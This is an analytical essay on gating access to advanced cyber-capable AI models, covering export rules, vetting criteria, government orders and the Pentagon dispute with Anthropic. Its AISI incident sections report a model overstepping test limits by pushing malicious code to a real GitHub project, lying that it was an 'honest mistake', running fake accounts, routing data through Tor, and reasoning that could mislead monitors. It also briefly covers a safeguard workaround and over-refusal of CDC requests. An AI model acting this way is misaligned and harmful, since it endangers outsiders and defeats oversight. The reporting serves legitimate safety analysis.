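Buyers can also get round a control on goods by using the goods remotely. Chinese laboratories had used advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, so no chip had to enter China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the United States responded by requiring a licence, since 19 November 2026, for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

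The new rule moves chip controls closer to use-based gating, since it depends on who uses the chip as well as where the chip is. Data centres will now have much the same difficulty as Anthropic and OpenAI, because a Chinese company could rent computing through a shell company in a third country. It is too early to say how often that will work. The US government has also briefly applied export controls to models themselves, as Kumari recounts in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

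### A trusted user and a model that went too far

In all these cases, somebody gets a model or a chip that they shouldn't have. But in July 2026, something went wrong with one of the most trustworthy users, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Developers let AISI switch off their safeguard classifiers so that it can test a model's full capabilities.

UK AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times and gave the models internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the simulation. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, of which Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions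 in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that its target got software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and submitted malicious code to a project there that had nothing to do with the test. It emailed the project's developer to urge approval. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when an outsider warned that the code was malicious, the model called it an "honest mistake", pretended to correct it, and tried to add it again. It also used fake accounts to pressure the developer, who never approved the change. The run ended only when the model reached its text limit.

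The unsanctioned behaviour started on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July because data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The team stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence that the behaviour caused real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

AISI takes some of the blame because in some runs mistakes in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means, and nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. But Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

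### Did the model know that the target was real?

Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", so it may have taken them for part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the incident with simulated tools, which could not affect anyone.

On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

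After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16 in place, it still attacked in every sample when it went on with the task. The researchers then added a section that told it outright not to attack, and it did so in 3 of 25 samples. A plain prohibition therefore helped far more than evidence about the victim, but it wasn't reliable. (AISI put it in the summary, and an instruction from the user might work better.)

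Mythos 5 often used bad arguments to defend its belief that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument across the models they tested, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect, on indirect evidence, that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks.

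The same excuse may mislead a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Anthropic maintains that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. But Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Anthropic had found one of its monitors would probably have missed an earlier attack by Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made the attack look justified. The two statements may refer to different monitors. Even so, a customer would be unwise to rely on the provider noticing in time.

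The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios to measure how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 1% or lower for four other models, including the newer Mythos 5.1 at 0.3%. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because its reasoning described the tool results as fabricated in 89% of its runs.

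Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original transcript. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of them, while three other models did so in 0–13%.

Both organisations found that newer Claude models behave much better. Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved better because they suspected a test. This suspicion appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of samples, but much more often in the later Claude models' reasoning. Providers therefore can't yet treat the problem as fixed, although the fall from 60% to 0.3% would be a major improvement if it carried over to real work.

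### What this means for approved users

The UK test was unusual, and AISI warns that it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives some idea. It describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases, which found four in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. In all four, Claude was working without cyber safeguards on security tests by the same outside partner, and a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

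Most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, so a rate of four in 481 million understates the risk when it has one. All the incidents happened in the setting most like an approved red team's work, with a hard target, few safeguards and a network connection. Project Glasswing's partners also had access to Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted, though AISI stresses that the exact configurations it tested are not commercially available.

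Checking applicants more carefully would not reduce this risk, because it exists even when every user is honest. In the decision rule, the risk lowers B, the benefit of giving access to one honest applicant. For example, a hospital benefits less from a model's security work if it occasionally has to apologise because the model attacked a third party by accident. If the accidents were bad enough, B would be negative, and the provider should refuse even an applicant it trusts completely.

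This is a good argument for keeping some capability-based limits on permissive versions. A safeguard classifier can block an exploit whether a criminal asked for it or the model wrote it unprompted. The classifiers on Anthropic's public models would probably have blocked the malicious code in the UK test. It is less clear that they would have stopped the fake accounts and the persuasive emails, which look much like ordinary office work.

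### Which countermeasure helps with which failure

Anthropic and OpenAI attach security conditions to approval, and each condition helps with some failures and not with others.

| Countermeasure | What it helps with | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys | Stolen passwords | Staff who share access willingly |
| Short-lived credentials | Stolen API keys | Fast thieves, and insiders who can get new credentials |
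| Seat limits | Theft, sharing and insiders | A malicious person with a seat |
| Background checks | Insiders with a record | Insiders without one |
| Bans on resale and unapproved products | Access passing to strangers | Firms that hide their customers |
| Comparing activity with the approved use | Changes of use, some theft | Misuse that resembles the approved work |
| Limits on outgoing connections | The model's own conduct, some insiders | Attacks on any system the limits allow |
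| Revocation | Every failure, once somebody notices | Harm done before then |

A hardware key signs a message tied to the real website's address. A fake login page has a different address, so a tester who falls for it gives away nothing the thief can use. But the key can't stop a tester from logging in and letting a friend type. One member of the Mythos Preview group had genuine credentials, and a hardware key would probably have made sharing them more awkward without preventing it.

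Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. An API key stolen at a random moment works for another three and a half days on average if the customer replaces it every week, and for another six months if the customer replaces it every year. Three and a half days is plenty of time for a single break-in but short for a long campaign. Anthropic requires customers in its two higher tiers to turn API keys off altogether. Its console keeps a workspace inactive until the settings comply, so Anthropic doesn't rely on the customer's word for this, as it does for background checks. OpenAI makes stolen keys harder to use by accepting API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses.

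Seat limits help because each additional user adds another chance of something going wrong. At the same 1 in 1,000 risk per user, a firm with 75 users has about a 7% chance of at least one case in a year, and a firm with 25 has about 2.5%. The limits do less for a programme as a whole. If 200 firms filled all 75 seats, there would be 15,000 users and about 15 cases a year. A limit can also encourage the sharing it is meant to prevent, since a firm with 80 testers and 75 seats may be tempted to share logins.

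If an organisation relies on outside testers, Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply for access in its own name, so that it can't use its client's approval. This closes a gap on the customer's side similar to the one the Mythos Preview group found on Anthropic's side.

OpenAI forbids approved customers from reselling access, building it into products for outsiders, or passing other people's requests through their accounts. Anthropic can remove an organisation that serves customers without approval. Like the use clauses in open-model licences, these bans work better on reputable companies than on dishonest ones, and a reseller can present its customers' requests as its own staff's. The rule is also harder to follow on Anthropic's Team plans, where approval covers every user and the customer can't separate internal work from client work, so Anthropic tells these customers not to serve clients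 from that account.

Few of the conditions deal with a change of use. Monitoring can catch some cases, but a firm's logs may look much the same for months after it changes owner and line of business. Providers could make approvals expire after a year, or whenever ownership changes, and ask for fresh evidence. Renewal would burden honest firms, though less than the original application.

Revocation works against every failure but always comes late. The delay was two weeks for the Mythos Preview group and up to three days for Mythos 5. Revocation can also hurt an honest customer. If a thief breaks into a hospital's account and the provider closes the account, the hospital loses its security tool during a break-in. The provider can reduce this harm by cancelling only the stolen credentials, if it can identify them.

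A limit on outgoing connections is the most useful condition for controlling the model's own conduct, and Anthropic requires one for its two higher tiers. OpenAI's list of approved addresses controls where requests come from, so it doesn't limit what the model can reach. A penetration-testing firm could allow connections only to the systems named in its client's contract. The model would then have no route to any other target, whether it started an attack itself or an employee told it to.

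AISI had isolated its test machines from its own systems but left the internet open. It no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Removing access is harder for a working red team, because testers often need tools from GitHub. Limiting access to a list of approved sites that included GitHub would still have let Mythos 5 reach the same maintainer. Keeping local copies of the tools avoids the problem but takes some preparation before each job.

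## Who sets the criteria, and who is left out?

Hardware keys, controlled devices and local copies of testing tools make approved access safer, but they cost a small firm much more per person. If meeting a provider's conditions costs $15,000 a year (an invented figure), a firm with 75 users pays $200 per user and a firm with six pays $2,500. Applying also takes a small firm more time per user, because much of the paperwork takes about as long whatever the firm's size.

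### Do the rules favour established organisations?

A provider that judges people by their organisation may admit mostly large, well-known ones. The rules of the two main cyber programmes, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, partly support this. Neither accepts individuals above its lowest tier, and Anthropic may ask a small firm for a second certified tester, which a consultant who works alone can't supply.

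Other requirements are easier to meet than they sound. Applicants can use an API account instead of an enterprise plan, and a company domain costs little. The rules also reward skill more than size by letting an established firm skip most of the documents if it has recently been credited with finding a flaw.

Institutions in poorer countries have a harder time meeting the criteria for access. Researchers at some well-established African universities use personal email addresses, and some countries don't issue the biosafety certificates that a provider might ask for. Some schemes also exclude people by location. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-Rosalind for American companies only. Ee and Kraprayoon describe the first Project Glasswing partners as heavily weighted towards large American firms, although much of the software and infrastructure the world relies on is elsewhere.

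An applicant can fail a check without being any riskier than one who passes. Suppose 10,000 testers work at accredited firms and 10,000 work alone, and each group includes 10 malicious people. The firms' documents let the provider exclude nine of their ten, but the independents have no such documents. The misuse rate falls to about 1 in 10,000 among the firms' remaining testers and stays at 1 in 1,000 among the independents. If the limit is 1 in 2,000, the provider will admit the first group and refuse the second. It has applied the decision rule correctly, but 9,990 honest independents are denied access because they cannot show that they differ from the ten malicious ones.

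Excluding people can make everyone less secure, because some of them maintain important software. Ee and Kraprayoon mention LiteLLM, a Python package that many AI agent frameworks depend on. Attackers inserted malicious code into it to steal login details from anyone who installed it. Helping the maintainer of such a package can have as large a benefit B as helping a big company.

### Three replies

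Providers can reply that their lowest tiers are open to individuals. That helps somebody who analyses malware or confirms flaws, but not an independent tester whose clients pay for working exploits.

In September 2026, OpenAI also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for defenders with few resources (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). The company wants them to use this support within six months. Water systems, electricity grids, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers in the United States come first, and OpenAI planned to extend the offer to partner countries within weeks. At the time, Daybreak had about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces.

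The sum is large, but spread over 20,000 organisations it would come to $50,000 each. Some of that is access to OpenAI's own products, which probably costs the company less than the stated value. The cost of running the models is a real barrier, though. Running Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much as running smaller models, according to *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt for the think tank IAPS.

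A subsidy doesn't help an applicant who can't prove they are legitimate, or a water utility with nobody to run the model. OpenAI has partial answers to both problems. It is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports public bodies across America, to train those bodies' security staff. More than 35 products and services from other companies include its cyber models, so a small utility could benefit through a security supplier without needing staff to run a permissive model itself. However, Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that suppliers will build much for hospitals, utilities and ports, because these customers are few, varied and short of money.

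The third reply is to make fairness part of the rules. Carter and Butchello's framework for biological tools makes balancing security with equitable access one of its two central principles. They want platforms to judge legitimacy by transparent, defensible and consistently applied criteria, and funders to offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly.

Applying the same rule to everyone won't by itself produce equal access. A platform that requires a university email address, for example, shuts out African researchers who use personal ones. A fairer rule would let applicants prove the same fact in other ways, such as a call to their department or a letter from a co-author. This takes more staff time per applicant, so platforms will probably do it only if someone funds the extra work.

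### June 2026: nationality as the criterion

So far the providers have set the criteria. In June 2026 the US government set some of its own.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their public release. A classified threshold determined which models the order covered, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI. A week after the order was signed, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

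On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the letter required a licence to provide either of two Anthropic models to any foreign national anywhere, including people already in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

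The letter didn't detail the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen the technique reveal only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without it. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It warned that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, nearly all new releases by any developer would stop.

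Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. But Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, had reviewed an analysis of the research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, he found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones.

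On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, only about 20 customers that the administration had approved could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI didn't name them. Hours later, Anthropic announced that it could restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, but the settlement covered only those two, so the government could issue a similar order about another model. OpenAI has since opened Sol to ordinary customers.

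Providers have a reasonable case for considering nationality. A foreign state's front organisation could pass a provider's other checks, and a passport is easier to verify than a user's purpose. US export law already treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a kind of export, and Homeland Security News Wire notes that a model's output can sometimes count as controlled technology. An employee who tests an unreleased model's knowledge of weapons might see such output.

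But nationality is a poor substitute for estimated use. Suppose 800,000 of a model's million users are foreign, and 90 of its 100 malicious users are. Excluding every foreigner would halve the misuse rate, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, but would also turn away about 80% of honest users. The check in the earlier example cut the rate by a factor of 19 while turning away 5% of honest applicants. Foreign states may account for more of the harm than these numbers reflect, but they are also the attackers best able to borrow an American's account.

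The order also didn't fit its apparent reason very well. If Fable 5's safeguards had failed, they had failed against American criminals too. A fault in the safeguards would justify a capability-based limit for everybody until Anthropic fixed it. That is what happened, but only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls that establish the nationality of AI users. A provider with such controls might be able to obey a similar order without cutting off Americans, but it would have to ask every user for identity documents.

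Homeland Security News Wire proposes a narrower approach, a published framework for vetting AI developers' foreign employees according to how risky their access is. This would again require estimating what each person is likely to do. A foreign engineer who handles model weights would be checked more thoroughly than one who works on the billing page.

### June 2026: official approval as the criterion

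The Sol release looks more like use-based gating, because the government approved particular customers. But nobody published the criteria or the names, so outsiders can't tell whether officials estimated how each customer would use Sol, considered the customer's importance to national security, or simply knew the customer well. OpenAI had concluded that Sol didn't cross its own risk threshold, so it isn't obvious that either of the company's usual rules would have limited the release to 20 customers.

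AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, who summed up the objection as "No law. No process. No oversight". OpenAI complied but didn't want such approval to become the long-term default.

Anthropic hadn't let outsiders check how it chose its Glasswing partners either. But a company that Anthropic turns down can try OpenAI, while one that the government turns down may have no alternative. If access depends on being in the government's favour, applicants also have a reason to avoid criticising the administration, even though such criticism has no bearing on how safely they would use a model. No evidence has emerged that political favour influenced the choice of the 20, but keeping the list unpublished does nothing to prevent it.

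RUSI expects the effects of American restrictions to spread abroad. European governments learned that they could lose a leading model overnight, which strengthens the case for building their own. Other countries may rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. The restrictions could therefore push honest foreign users towards models that no American provider can monitor.

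### The Pentagon dispute

Most of the difficulties in judging applicants come from not knowing who they are. Anthropic knew who it was dealing with in the Pentagon's case, but the two disagreed about what the Pentagon could use the model for.

Anthropic began supplying Claude Gov, a version of its model for national security users, in March 2025. Its terms allowed uses that Anthropic restricts for ordinary customers, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too, and it refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the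 Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which lets the department exclude a company from defence contracts.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records Anthropic's reasons. The company didn't think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also thought AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

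The Pentagon mainly argued that the government answers for military decisions and is already bound by law, so a supplier shouldn't have a veto over lawful ones. It also feared that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, makes a similar case. It argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but an essential supplier that keeps control over lawful uses leaves commanders uncertain what they can count on.

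The Pentagon could cite a real but modest example of such trouble. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), America's public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which had safeguards designed for unknown users. Claude refused some of the CDC's requests, even though the agency was about as trustworthy as a customer can be. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

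Both arguments have merit, and better vetting wouldn't have settled the dispute. Using the misuse rate p in the decision rule means assuming that the provider and everyone else agree on what counts as harm. They agree about extortion but may disagree about mass surveillance that a government considers lawful, and knowing exactly who the customer is doesn't resolve that disagreement. A provider therefore has to decide which organisations to trust and, separately, which uses to permit, as Anthropic did when it trusted the Pentagon with almost everything but withheld two uses.

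Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing even those restrictions, which existed only in the contract, and it couldn't see what the Pentagon did with the model. There was therefore less reason to fear that Anthropic would switch something off mid-operation, but the limits also depended on the customer's honesty. A provider that wanted stronger limits would need monitoring or remote control, which are the powers a military customer has most reason to refuse.

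### Where the courts stand

The government used two laws to label Anthropic a risk, and the company challenged each in a separate court. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier, but it could not impose such broad penalties.

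On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. As Huamani reports in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would train in more. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, denying that the law covers "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

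The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but doesn't bar it from the rest of the government. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the reasoning. The firm asks whether a cloud company that would cut off a government customer over unpaid bills is also a risk, if the mere ability to alter a product makes its supplier one.

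In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government urged the court on 18 November to decline (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail. But in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says this one will probably succeed, because the same court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

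As long as the ruling stands, a provider can still restrict how a government customer uses its model, but it risks losing much more than that customer's business.

### Who should decide?

The provider knows its model best and can see how people use it, unless it has agreed not to look. It can change a rule within days when a new kind of misuse appears. If several providers decide separately, one bad judgement doesn't exclude an applicant from every model. But a provider sells the product, so it has a reason to favour large customers. RUSI describes the present rules as fragmented and ad hoc, and asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are excluded.

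**Governments** have information that companies lack. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that developers design their programmes without classified intelligence on threats or a full picture of which systems essential services depend on. They want a federal task force to identify the most important defenders, and officials to negotiate access for them with the developers. Ee and Kraprayoon add that governments can pay for what companies won't, such as engineers to install the tools at a water utility. They cite an American programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated tools that find and fix flaws in hospital systems.

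These are mostly proposals for the government to add people to the list. The June order took people off it, which needs much stronger justification because a mistaken ban can cut off a hospital in the middle of an attack, a worse outcome than wasting money on a mistaken subsidy. A government is also a customer, and its own plans for using the models are contested. Writing for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards should cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. Officials who approve everyone's uses, including their own department's, are badly placed to provide those safeguards.

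Law can limit this discretion. RUSI contrasts the classified American threshold with the EU's AI Act, which publishes the conditions under which the EU's AI Office may demand access to a model for evaluation. Those conditions govern a regulator's access, not a customer's, but a law on customers' access could also publish its conditions.

**An independent verifier** would check applicants once for all providers. A six-person firm could then submit its documents a single time, to reviewers who aren't selling it anything. RUSI doesn't propose such a body, but it wants shared standards, partly because a company negotiating alone with a government is easier to pressure than one that can point to an industry-wide rule.

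The drawback is that the verifier's mistakes carry over to every provider. The table compares one shared check with separate checks by three providers. As in the worked example, each check passes 95% of honest applicants and 5% of malicious ones, and everyone applies to all three providers.

| | Honest applicants refused by every provider | Malicious applicants admitted by at least one |
|---|---|---|
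| Three separate checks | 0.0125% | 14% |
| One shared check | 5% | 5% |

A shared check is better than separate checks by three providers at keeping malicious people out, but much worse for honest people whom it misjudges. Both differences would be smaller in practice than if the three providers' errors were independent, because the providers would often make the same mistakes. For example, a consultant without a certificate will probably fail all three checks for the same reason. Still, a shared verifier would need a better appeals process than any single provider does.

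**A professional body** could vouch for its members, much as a medical council registers doctors. Other testers can judge whether somebody's work is genuine far better than a reviewer with a checklist, and they may know a two-person firm that has no public profile. The body could also expel members who break its rules, which would give them a reason to comply. Anthropic already relies on such groups when it accepts a testing accreditation or membership of FIRST as evidence. But established members may set fees and entry requirements that keep out competitors, and some countries have no suitable body. Self-taught researchers, who find many flaws, may not belong to one even where it exists.

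Dividing the work among the four looks better than giving it all to any one of them. Legislation could set the limits on the most dangerous capabilities and the grounds on which a government may intervene. Verifiers and professional bodies could establish who applicants are and what they have done. The provider would then decide on each request and watch for misuse, since it can usually see best how people use the model. Military uses would still need political agreement, because no verifier can settle whether a lawful use is acceptable.

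### Criteria, reasons and appeals

Whoever sets the criteria, publishing them helps small firms know what to submit and lets outsiders question whether a requirement has anything to do with misuse. A provider can publish the kinds of evidence it accepts but keep its fraud-detection methods private, to limit how much this helps impostors. Refusal rates by country and organisation size would show who the criteria exclude in practice.

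A refusal should at least tell applicants whether they could not be verified or are suspected of being likely to misuse the model. Unverified applicants can send another document, but those under suspicion need to know what the specific suspicion is and have a chance to rebut it. Anthropic was not told in June, when it had to guess at the government's concern from a conversation and a report it believed had prompted the concern. When a full explanation would expose an intelligence source, an independent reviewer with security clearance could examine the evidence on the applicant's behalf.

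Appeals are hard to get right because the people who appeal are a riskier group than the original applicants. In the worked example, the check refused 4,995 honest people and 95 malicious ones, so about 1 in 54 of those refused is malicious. If they all appealed and a reviewer readmitted 80% of the honest people and 10% of the malicious ones, about 1 in 420 of those readmitted would be malicious. That is well over the earlier limit of about 1 in 1,000, so the appeal would do more harm than good.

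If the reviewer readmitted only 2% of the malicious people, the rate would be about 1 in 2,100, and nearly 4,000 honest applicants would get their access back. To stay within the limit, an appeal has to be about 19 times as likely to readmit an honest person as a malicious one, which means it must distinguish between them as well as the original check did. A second look at the same documents is unlikely to achieve that, but a call to a former client might, and a consultant who works alone can usually name one.
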